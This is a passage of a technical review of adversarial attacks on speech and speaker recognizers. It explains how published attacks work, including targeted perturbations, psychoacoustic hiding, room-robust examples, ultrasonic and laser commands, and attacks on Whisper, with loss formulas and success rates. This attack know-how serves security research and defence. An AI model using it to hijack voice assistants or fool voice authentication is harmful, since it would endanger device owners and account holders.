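# Audio adversarial attacks on speech and speaker recognition: how the published attacks compare, and which ones work through the air

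## What are these attacks, and how do they reach a speech system?

An audio adversarial attack deliberately alters a sound so that a machine misinterprets it while a person notices little or nothing. The target may be automatic speech recognition (ASR), which phone assistants, smart speakers and transcription services use to turn speech into text. It may also be speaker recognition, which determines who is speaking and which some banks and device makers use to check identity. An attack on a speech recognizer might cause a pop song to be transcribed as a command to unlock a door, while an attack on a speaker recognizer might let a stranger's voice pass as the account holder's.

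The idea came from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful adversarial attack on a speech recognizer to 2015 and the first on a speaker recognizer to 2018. Most of the attacks that people still cite by name (Houdini, CommanderSong, FakeBob, Metamorph, Devil's Whisper, AdvPulse, Occam) date from 2017 to 2021. Vendors have since replaced the systems those attacks broke, so the published success rates apply to the older systems.

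### How a speech recognizer works

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter samples that voltage thousands of times a second. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks a system in which one second of sound becomes 16,000 whole numbers. This list of numbers is the waveform, which an attacker alters.

Next, according to *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), software picks out the stretches that contain speech and passes them through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies that carry little speech. It then cuts the sound into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a small set of numbers called features.

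The classic features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which take four operations to compute. A Fourier transform finds how much energy the frame holds at each frequency. A mel filter regroups those energies to imitate the ear, giving most weight to the range from 100 Hz to 8 kHz. A logarithm compresses them, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. A cosine transform then rewrites the result as a sum of waves, and the software keeps only the few components that carry most of the information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, observed that newer recognizers were dropping the cosine transform, since neural networks work well without it. Even without that step, the process discards information, so two waveforms that sound quite different to a person can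 have nearly the same features, and one family of attacks relies entirely on this.

A neural network processes the features frame by frame. In DeepSpeech, the open-source recognizer that Carlini and Wagner used, the network outputs a probability for each letter, the space, and a special "blank" symbol at every frame. There are 50 frames per second, far more than the number of letters anyone speaks in that time, so most letters occupy several frames. Decoding turns this output into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. The string "ll-oo-ck" (with a hyphen for the blank) becomes "lock", and "l-oo-ok" becomes "look", because the blank between the o's keeps them from merging.

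Many different strings reduce to the same phrase. The probability of a phrase $p$ is therefore a sum over every string $\pi$ that reduces to it, and the probability of one string is the product of its per-frame probabilities:

$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. There are too many possible phrases to check them all, so the decoder either takes the most likely symbol in each frame or uses beam search, which keeps a shortlist of promising strings as it moves through the frames. Other recognizers, such as those built with the Kaldi toolkit, assign probabilities to fragments of speech sounds and use a language model to assemble likely words.

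The path from waveform to probabilities is one long calculation, so an attacker who holds the network's weights can work out how a small change in each of the 16,000 audio samples per second would shift the output. Carlini and Wagner did this by running the calculation backwards through the network and the feature extraction to the raw samples.

### How a speaker recognizer works

Speaker recognition begins with the same filtering and the same kind of features as speech recognition. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the FakeBob attack, points out that a speech recognizer is designed to ignore who is talking, whereas a speaker recognizer treats the words as noise.

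The designers first train a background model on many voices, which captures what an average speaker sounds like. Each user then enrolls by supplying some speech, and the system stores a model of that person's voice. When an unknown recording $x$ arrives, the system computes a score $S_i(x)$ for every enrolled speaker $i$, and compares the best score with a preset threshold $\theta$:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i S_i(x) & \text{if } \max_i S_i(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

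Suppose an open-set identification system has a threshold of 0.7, and a recording scores 0.6 for Bob and 0.4 for Alice (these numbers are invented). Bob is the closest match, but the system rejects the speaker because 0.6 is below the threshold. Closed-set identification has no threshold and always picks someone, so it would identify the same recording as Bob. Verification checks a single claimed identity and either accepts or rejects it. Some verification systems also require a fixed sentence, which improves accuracy on short recordings.

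Lowering the threshold admits more impostors (false positives), while raising it locks out more genuine users (false negatives). Papers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the value at which the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A lower equal error rate is better, and some attack papers report damage as an increase in this rate.

Researchers disagree about how far an attack on speech recognition carries over to speaker recognition. Chen and colleagues, in the FakeBob paper, expect attacks tailored to one to fail on the other, because the two systems extract different things from the signal. Abdullah and colleagues think an attack on a speech recognizer can generally work unchanged on a speaker recognizer, because the pipelines share most of their stages. However, the examples they cite are attacks on the shared filtering and feature extraction. Both positions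 may be right about different attacks, since a speaker recognizer doesn't output sentences that an attack could target, and a speech recognizer has no acceptance threshold to clear.

### What makes a sound an adversarial example

Take an original sound $x$ and add a second signal $\delta$, the perturbation. The sum $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the model $f$ gets it wrong and a listener would still take it for $x$. To find such a $\delta$, the attacker solves an optimization problem, which in its general form is

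$$\min_{\delta} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + c \cdot \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The first term is a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches the attacker's target $t$. The second term is a penalty on the size of the perturbation, and the constant $c$ sets its weight relative to the loss. A large $c$ keeps the perturbation quiet but may stop the attack from reaching the target, while a small $c$ lets the attack succeed but with audible noise. Some papers replace the penalty with a hard limit, $\lVert \delta \rVert < \varepsilon$, and allow any perturbation within it. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer replaces the target with the correct output and flips the sign of the loss, so that the search moves away from the correct output.

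The attacker searches by running the current sound through the model, comparing the output with the target, changing the waveform slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeating until the output matches the target. Without access to the model's weights, the attacker has to estimate that direction by trying variations of the sound and observing the outputs.

The size $\lVert \delta \rVert$ can be measured in several ways. The $L_2$ norm adds up the squared changes over the whole clip, while the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. Both come from image research, and neither measures what a person hears. Abdullah and colleagues note that a clip can have a small $L_2$ distance from the original and still sound jarring.

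### How researchers sort the attacks

Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows, what output the attacker wants, what sound carries the attack, and how that sound reaches the system. Recent surveys still use most of these distinctions. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) includes knowledge, goal and channel in its taxonomy, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey about robots and other machines that sense and act, divides audio attacks into white-box and black-box, digital and physical.

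Abdullah and colleagues divide a recognizer into its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, network and decoder, and grade attackers by how many of these parts they know.

| Setting | What the attacker knows | Example from Abdullah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Every component, including the weights | Open-source recognizers such as Kaldi |
| Grey-box | Some components | A commercial speaker recognizer with published feature extraction |
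| Black-box | Only the task, plus whatever the system returns | A cloud transcription service or a home assistant |
| No-box | Nothing, and no way to see any output | A system that transcribes intercepted phone calls |

A black-box attacker's progress depends heavily on what the system returns. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock", to which a model assigns 90% for LOCK, 7% for LOOK and 3% for LOKK. An attacker who sees these scores can tell that a change which lowers LOCK from 90% to 85% is helping. An attacker who sees only the final text, called the decision, gets "lock" both times and learns almost nothing. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Occam, found that Google's and Microsoft's transcription services returned a confidence value with the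 text, while those of Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the text. Each input the attacker submits is a query. Commercial services charge for queries, and a long run of them may alert the provider.

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. Some targets are harder to reach than others. Turning "lock" into "clock", for example, is probably easier than turning it into "open". An untargeted attack is enough for a caller who wants to keep an automatic wiretap from producing a readable transcript, because garbled text will do. Carlini and Wagner dismiss untargeted attacks on speech recognition as usually uninteresting because a misspelled word does little for an adversary. That reasoning applies to someone who wants to command a device, but not to the caller.

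In speaker recognition, "untargeted" can describe two different aims. In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues use it for attacks that make the system mistake an outsider for any one of the enrolled users, which is enough to open a shared door. Lan and colleagues also include attacks that make the system fail to identify the speaker, which helps someone avoid recognition. In speaker verification, there is only one enrolled voice to imitate, so targeted and untargeted impersonation are the same.

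The sound that carries the attack determines what a bystander notices. Carlini and Wagner mostly altered recorded speech, so a listener hears the original sentence. CommanderSong hides its commands in popular songs. Older attacks such as Cocaine Noodles and Hidden Voice Commands distort a spoken command until people hear only noise, while preserving the acoustic features the recogniser uses. They fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely, because there is no harmless original for the listener to recognise. AdvPulse uses a perturbation lasting less than a second, which an attacker can add to someone else's speech. Some perturbations work on only one recording, while a universal perturbation works on many, including recordings the attacker never had.

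Attacks also differ in how the audio reaches the system. In an over-the-line attack, the attacker submits a digital file and every sample arrives intact. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up along with echoes and background noise. In an over-the-telephone attack, the network also compresses the signal and may lose parts of it. Lan and colleagues rank the three routes in that order, from easiest to hardest. Carlini and Wagner explicitly assumed the file route, and Zheng and colleagues note that the resulting examples fail over the air.

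In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues counted 48 attack scenarios by combining two attack goals, two pairings of speaker gender (same or different), two routes, three recognition tasks and two kinds of information the system returns. Eight of these drop out because the two goals coincide in verification, and the team tested 16 of the remaining 40. A paper's headline figure usually describes a few such scenarios.

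### How researchers measure an attack

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. (Lan and colleagues abbreviate attack success rate to ASR, which speech researchers also use for automatic speech recognition.) Papers count success differently, and this can change the rate a lot. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. Zheng and colleagues, testing their loudspeaker attack on five voice assistants, counted a clip as successful if the device obeyed it at least once in three plays. By that rule, 26 of 50 attempts (52%) succeeded. If the three plays were independent, a success rate of about 22% per play would produce that figure. They probably are not independent, since the same clip in the same quiet room tends to give the same result, but the calculation shows how much a retry rule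 can raise the rate.

Word error rate gives partial credit by counting the words a transcript has wrong, missing or added and dividing by the number of words in the reference text. If the reference is "the train leaves at noon" and the recognizer outputs "the train leaves at new", one word in five is wrong, so the rate is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% when the recognizer inserts many extra words. An attacker with a target phrase wants a low rate measured against that phrase, while one who only wants to ruin the transcript wants a high rate measured against what the speaker said.

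Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how loud the perturbation is. It compares the power of the original, $P_x$, with the power of the perturbation, $P_\delta$, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta} \ \text{dB}$$

At 0 dB the original sound and the perturbation have equal power, and every additional 10 dB multiplies the ratio of original to perturbation by ten. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 14.23 dB for Occam, the attack they ran on cloud services with digital files. Since $10^{1.423}$ is about 26, the original sound had about 26 times the power of the perturbation. Their loudspeaker attack averaged 9.65 dB, a ratio of about 9. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the perturbations had roughly a fifth and a third of the originals' amplitude.

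Carlini and Wagner use decibels differently. They subtract the original's highest peak from the perturbation's, both in decibels, so a quieter perturbation gives a more negative number. Their first version averaged −31 dB, which puts the perturbation's peak at about one thirty-fifth of the original's. Some published tables list these values in the same column as true SNRs, for which a quieter perturbation gives a higher number.

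A high SNR does not guarantee that an attack will go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues explain that noise that blends into the background can go unheard at a low SNR, while a burst in one short stretch may stand out even though the average over the clip looks excellent. In a listening test, they compared their loudspeaker attack with a crude alternative that mixes a spoken command into the original sound at 7 dB, a ratio of 5. After one hearing, the 37 volunteers made out more than half of the hidden phrase in 84 to 88% of the crude clips, depending on the device the clips had fooled, but in only 4 to 12% of the crafted clips. The SNRs of the two kinds of clip differed by less than 3 dB, which could hardly account for that gap by itself, so most of it must come from how the command is blended into the sound. Listening tests are better evidence of audibility than SNR, though volunteers aged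 19 to 24 who know they are listening for something are not typical bystanders.

### Why ultrasonic and laser commands are a different problem

Two well-known attacks on voice assistants involve no adversarial example at all. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice commands by ultrasound, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The method relies on a defect of microphone hardware, which ought to respond in proportion to its input but also responds slightly to the input's square. Let $m(t)$ be the spoken command and let it control the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, so that the microphone receives $s = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. The microphone's output is $As + Bs^2$, with $A$ and $B$ constants of the hardware. Squaring the cosine leaves a part that no longer oscillates at ultrasonic frequency, and expanding it gives

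$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\big)$$

The term $B\,m(t)$ is the command, back in the audible range. The device's filter removes the ultrasound and passes the command on. Zhang and colleagues got seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, to accept such commands.

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) did something similar with a laser. The type of microphone used in phones and smart speakers responds to light as though it were sound, so a beam whose brightness follows the waveform of a command makes the microphone produce that command as an electrical signal. The team controlled devices through closed windows and from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely use. Ultrasonic attacks had reached less than 8 metres.

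In both cases the microphone delivers a clear command and the speech recognizer transcribes it correctly, so there is no perturbation to optimize and no model error to exploit. Retraining the recognizer would not remove the flaw. The natural remedies are changes to the hardware or filters for signals that no human voice could have produced. Reviewers classify these attacks differently. Abdullah and colleagues list both in the same tables as CommanderSong, under "miscellaneous", while the 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues gives attacks on the microphone their own class and marks SNR and listening tests as "not applied" for them.

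Another reason not to count replayed recordings and cloned voices as adversarial attacks is that a person in the room would hear the same voice that the machine accepts. Noise-like commands are a borderline case. They don't exploit the network's weak points either, but they do exploit the information that feature extraction discards, and feature extraction is part of the recognizer.

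## How is a recognizer made to hear a chosen sentence?

An attacker who has a recognizer's weights must choose which quantity to optimize and how to keep the added noise quiet. Four white-box attacks published between 2017 and 2019 differ mainly in these two choices. Apart from one small test with a phone, all their reported successes were on audio submitted as digital files.

### Houdini and the trouble with word error rate

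An attacker who wants to ruin a transcript cannot use gradient methods to directly raise its word error rate, the measure speech researchers use to judge transcripts. A tiny change to the waveform usually leaves every word unchanged, so the error rate stays the same until a word flips, and then it jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction to follow.

The usual way round this was to attack the loss function on which the network's designers had trained it, because that does change smoothly. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, objected that nobody had proved that the training loss tracks the word error rate. They proposed a substitute that contains the error rate itself:

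$$\bar{\ell}_H = \Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ is a wrong one, $g$ is the network's score for a transcript, and $\gamma$ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution. The last factor, $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, is the word error rate of the wrong transcript. The probability in front of it ranges from close to 0 when the correct transcript scores far higher to close to 1 when the wrong one does.

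Suppose one word in five is wrong in the incorrect transcript, an error rate of 0.2. If the two transcripts score equally, the probability is one half and the substitute loss is 0.1. If the incorrect transcript leads by two points, the probability is about 0.98 and the loss is about 0.195. The loss can never exceed the error rate of 0.2, so an attacker who raises the loss raises a lower bound on the true error rate. The loss also has a simple gradient, which is largest when the two scores are close.

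To test this on speech, Cisse and colleagues trained a recognizer modelled on DeepSpeech 2 and attacked 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They altered each clip with the Houdini loss and, separately, with the training loss, at several limits on the size of the perturbation. Houdini degraded recognition more at every limit, and at the smallest it produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the training loss did.

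The error rate in the formula probably doesn't explain the gain. The team used the same wrong transcript, "Forty Two", for every clip, so the word error rate of that phrase is a constant for any given clip. That constant changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and the standard step under an $L_\infty$ limit uses only the gradient's sign. The gain more likely comes from the margin between the scores, which moves the sound toward one particular wrong transcript and away from the right one, whereas the training loss only moves it away from the right one.

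About 100 people then took a listening test. They heard an original clip and its altered version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They were right for 53.73% of the 100 clips; guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues did not state the perturbation size of those clips, so the result can't be matched to a particular amount of damage.

Houdini was much weaker at producing a chosen sentence. It could move a transcript toward a similar-sounding target. With "a green thank saint frenzier" as the target for a clip about Saint Francis Xavier, the recognizer produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript was wrong but not close to the target. The team concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

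They also played some of the altered clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, a system whose weights they did not have. It transcribed the originals almost correctly, but it transcribed the altered version of a sentence that began "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". This was early evidence that an untargeted attack could carry over to a commercial recognizer. The paper prints only a few examples and gives no success rate, so readers can't tell how often the attack worked.

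### Carlini and Wagner: any sentence, from any recording

The following year, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could choose the sentence freely. They used the loss that Houdini had tried to replace, the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss used to train DeepSpeech. CTC is a method for training on recordings in which nobody has marked where each letter falls. The CTC loss for a target phrase is the negative logarithm of that phrase's total probability, summed over every string of frame symbols that collapses to it.

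A clip three frames long is enough to show how an attacker uses this. Suppose the network outputs the following (invented) probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Three strings with a nonzero probability collapse to "no": "noo", "n-o" and "no-". Their probabilities add up to 0.588, so the transcript reads "no". The attacker wants "go". The five strings that collapse to it, "ggo", "goo", "g-o", "-go" and "go-", have a total probability of 0.192, which makes the loss $-\ln 0.192 = 1.65$. If a perturbation swaps the values for "n" and "g" in the first frame, the probability of "go" rises to 0.652, the loss falls to 0.43, and the transcript changes to "go". Every small transfer of probability from "n" to "g" lowers the loss, even while the transcript still reads "no".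 The search can therefore follow the slope of the loss all the way to "go", which it could not do with the word error rate.

Carlini and Wagner solved

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss, $t$ is the target phrase and $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the perturbation's peak relative to the peak of the original. The constant $c$ here multiplies the loss, so a large $c$ favours reaching the target over staying quiet. They began with a generous limit $\tau$, and whenever the search found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the limit and resumed from there until no solution remained. They tried a direct penalty on the loudest sample first, but found that the search oscillates around a solution without settling.

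The experiment used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each clip. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The perturbation averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (loudest) to −45 dB (quietest). Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, while a longer original recording made the attack easier. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card worked on ten at once.

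The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. In the three-frame example, it still pushes for more "g" in the first frame after the transcript has already become "go". So Carlini and Wagner designed a loss that stops once the wanted symbol is ahead. For a frame with scores $y$ and wanted symbol $t$, it is

$$\max\Big(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\Big)$$

In the first frame this is 0.5 before the swap and 0 after it. The formula printed in the paper reverses the two terms, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. They also gave each character its own constant $c_i$, because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant large enough for the hardest would add needless noise to the rest. Computing this loss requires knowing which symbol belongs in which frame, so they ran the CTC attack first, then refined the perturbation with the resulting alignment fixed.

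The refined version's perturbation averaged −38 dB, with a peak amplitude less than half what it was before. In exchange, the attack works reliably only against a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

The same method also made the recognizer transcribe five-second clips of classical music as a chosen sentence, with perturbations averaging −20 dB. At −18 dB, it could make DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, the most it can produce. Erasing speech was the easiest task, since perturbations below −45 dB were enough to make the recognizer output nothing. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack, because the attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep the useful ones.

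An attack on DeepSpeech needs many small steps to produce a chosen sentence. For images, a single step in the direction of the gradient is often enough to produce a wrong label. On DeepSpeech, such a step can make the transcript wrong, but the loss falls at first and then levels off far above the point at which the target sentence appears. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the feature extraction and the network's long chain of recurrent layers, which make the output respond nonlinearly to changes in the audio.

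Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the hidden sentence in their examples. They could make examples that survived such noise by optimizing over many random samples of it, but this made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Examples that survived MP3 compression needed a perturbation about 15 dB louder than the original. They wrote that none of the examples stayed adversarial when played through a loudspeaker, which limited the threat in practice, but they expected later researchers to overcome this.

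### Hiding the noise beneath the sound

Limiting the loudest sample of the added noise leaves faint noise spread evenly through the clip, including the pauses, where nothing covers it. An attacker can hide the noise better by using auditory masking, in which a loud tone raises the level that other tones at nearby frequencies must reach before a person can hear them. MP3 encoders calculate this effect to decide which parts of a recording they can discard, and an attacker can use the same calculation to add noise where the original recording would cover it.

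Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, applied this to Kaldi. They used the MP3 model to calculate a hearing threshold for each frequency at each moment of the original recording. At every step of the search, they multiplied the gradient by the margin left between the perturbation and its limit. Where the perturbation had reached its limit, the gradient became zero and the noise stopped growing. They let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels, because the thresholds alone proved too strict.

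Another difficulty with Kaldi is that many sequences of speech-sound fragments can yield the same sentence. Speaking a sentence more slowly produces the same fragments, but each lasts for more frames. The team used Kaldi's forced alignment tool to find the timing of the target sentence that best fit the original recording.

They measured the effect of each part on 70 clips, using the word error rate against the hidden sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. Without thresholds or alignment, the rate was 1.43%, but the noise was clearly audible. Adding the thresholds, with an allowance of 20 dB, raised the rate to 64.29%. Then adding forced alignment lowered it to 36.43% and also reduced the noise.

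The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% comes from an easier test. The team paired recordings with random target sentences, excluded pairs in which the target was too long for the clip, and ran the search until Kaldi produced the exact sentence or the search reached a generous step limit. Of 100 attempts, two failed for speech with an allowance of 40 dB, and nine failed for music with no allowance. Attacking a ten-second clip took less than two minutes on a desktop processor. The team fed all the audio directly into the recognizer, assuming a perfect channel.

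In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners with headphones typed out what they heard. Their error rate was 12.59% on the original clips and 12.61% on the altered ones, and none of them made out a hidden command. This shows that the command was unintelligible, but not that the noise was inaudible. A second group, 27 after exclusions, compared the sound quality of different versions. They clearly preferred the clips made with hearing thresholds to those made without, but usually still rated the original higher. Music and birdsong hid the perturbation better than speech because the attacker does not have to cover up existing words.

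*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) attacks Lingvo, Google's neural recognizer. In Lingvo, one network encodes the whole recording and another writes the text piece by piece, using the encoded sound at each step; it doesn't use CTC. The attack's loss is the ordinary cross-entropy between this output and the target sentence, plus a second term for masking.

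To compute the threshold, the attacker cuts the original into short overlapping windows and finds how much power each window has at each frequency. The peaks that are loud enough to hear and stand out from their neighbours count as maskers. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency by an amount that falls off on both sides, and the threshold for the window combines these with the quietest level a person can hear in silence. For a window with frequencies $k$, the masking loss is

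$$\ell_\theta(x, \delta) = \operatorname{mean}_k \; \max\big\{\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big\}$$

where $\bar{p}_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level in decibels and $\theta_x(k)$ is the threshold set by the original. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 35 dB costs nothing there, while one at 46 dB costs 6. Schönherr and colleagues held the noise back by shrinking the gradient. Qin and colleagues instead made excess noise part of the quantity that the search minimizes.

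Minimizing both terms from the start worked badly, because it is hard to force a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network. So Qin and colleagues began as Carlini and Wagner had, by finding a small perturbation that produced the target and gradually tightening the limit on its loudest sample. They then removed that limit and turned on the masking term, giving it more weight whenever Lingvo still produced the target and less when the target was lost. The final perturbation may contain more energy than the one from the first stage, but that energy is where the original audio masks it. Olivier and Raj (2021) ran the attack against their own defence in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. They did not report SNR for it because masking changes how listeners perceive the noise without lowering the amount needed.

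The attack made Lingvo output the target sentence for all 1,000 LibriSpeech clips, each with a different target about as long as the original sentence. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, dropped three who failed obvious check questions, and had the rest judge 100 of the clips through headphones. Listeners could replay the clips as often as they liked. For comparison, the team made versions of the same clips with Carlini and Wagner's method.

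| Question | Unaltered clip | Qin and colleagues' version | Carlini and Wagner's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is the original? (share choosing correctly) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes, with the original as the other clip) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The first question is the closest to a real attack, because a bystander has no original to compare with. On that question, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When people could compare both versions, they chose the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is therefore accurate for a clip heard on its own.

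### A version for simulated rooms

These clips failed completely when Qin and colleagues passed them through a simulated room, as did Carlini and Wagner's. To build a version that survives echoes, the team used a simulator that takes a room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone and the time echoes take to die away, and produces a room impulse response $r$. Convolving a sound with $r$, which adds up the delayed and weakened copies that reach the microphone, gives the sound as it would arrive there. The attacker does not know the exact room, only the range of rooms it might be, so the search minimizes the average loss over many of them:

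$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[\, \ell_{net}(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y) \,\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the effect of one simulated room, $\mathcal{T}$ is the collection of rooms, and $y$ is now the target sentence. Each step of the search adjusts the perturbation for one room drawn at random from $\mathcal{T}$.

The team prepared the attack with 1,000 random rooms and tested it on 100 clips in 100 new rooms. Lingvo produced the exact target sentence in 63% of cases, or 65% with a slightly louder perturbation. The echoes also seriously impaired recognition of ordinary speech, which Lingvo transcribed without error only 31% of the time in those rooms.

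Adding the masking term reduced the success rate to about 50%, and the perturbation was still easy to hear. When asked whether a clip contained noise, 83% of listeners said yes with masking, compared with 100% without masking and 6% for unaltered speech. Surviving the echoes required a much stronger perturbation, and masking could hide only part of it. Qin and colleagues say these clips do not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker. The clips that listeners could hardly detect are therefore not the ones that survived simulated rooms, and neither set fully worked over the air. *Imperio* (2019), an attack on Kaldi that did work over the air, can also run with or without hearing thresholds.

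### Do these attacks still work on recent recognizers?

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of speech, copes with accents and background noise much better than the recognizers above. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness also protects it from deliberate perturbations. They attacked every size of the model with full access to its weights and submitted the audio as files.

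Carlini and Wagner's attack did badly at first when adapted to Whisper. Whisper, like Lingvo, writes its transcript one piece at a time, and the first piece was especially hard to change. The attack began to work once Olivier and Raj gave that piece extra weight in the loss. They used one fixed target, a command telling a Google assistant to open a web page, and counted only exact transcriptions as successes. They also ran an untargeted attack with a fixed limit on the noise. The table gives their results for five of the nine models, with the targeted attack in the last two columns.

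| Whisper model | Word error rate, clean speech | With random noise as loud as the speech | Untargeted attack at 35 dB SNR | Clips transcribed as the target | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, English only | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| tiny, multilingual | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
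| small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the speech has about 3,000 times the power of the perturbation. A perturbation this quiet still did more damage to the largest model than random noise as powerful as the speech. Whisper's training had made it much more resistant to random noise than a comparable recognizer trained only on LibriSpeech, but the two performed about equally badly under the untargeted attack.

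Whisper was somewhat more resistant to attacks that target a chosen sentence. The LibriSpeech recognizer produced the target for every clip, and the larger multilingual Whisper models needed louder perturbations. Each attack took a long time to compute, so the team ran only 17 per model, and with so few clips the difference between 9 and 14 successes could easily be chance. Olivier and Raj state that they counted a success only above 30 dB, but the average for the large model is 26.6 dB, so some of the successes in the table must fall below that cutoff.

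Whisper's design also gives attackers new openings. Its multilingual versions first identify the language being spoken, and Olivier and Raj found that they could change the result with a perturbation at 45 dB. The word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, languages with little training data. Whisper ends each transcript with a marker, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) explains that a short sound placed before the speech can make the model produce this marker at once and transcribe nothing. Carlini and Wagner also found silence the easiest target.

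Work from 2026 covers ruined transcripts more than chosen sentences. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper-small on LibriSpeech, where its normal word error rate was 4.75%. Projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly follows the gradient and trims the perturbation back to a size limit, raised the error rate to 61%. The silencing attack raised it to 99.5%. Versions of the model trained on adversarial examples had error rates of 8 to 10% under projected gradient descent and about 6% under the silencing attack.

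Those low figures probably overstate the protection, because Liao and colleagues built every perturbation on the ordinary Whisper-small and played the same files to the defended versions, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. In 2021, Olivier and Raj tested an adaptive attacker against older recognizers, which they defended by adding random noise to the input and combining several transcripts. The attacker needed perturbations about ten times larger to get even part of the target sentence transcribed. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 tests on Whisper's multilingual base model, a simple form of this defence cut the word error rate under attack from 90% to 36%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

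Liao and colleagues also proposed an attack that gets past these defences by leaving the waveform alone during the search. A frozen network $E$ converts the speech into a sequence of abstract features, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to those features, and a frozen vocoder $V$, a network that generates sound, turns the result back into speech:

$$x_{adv} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

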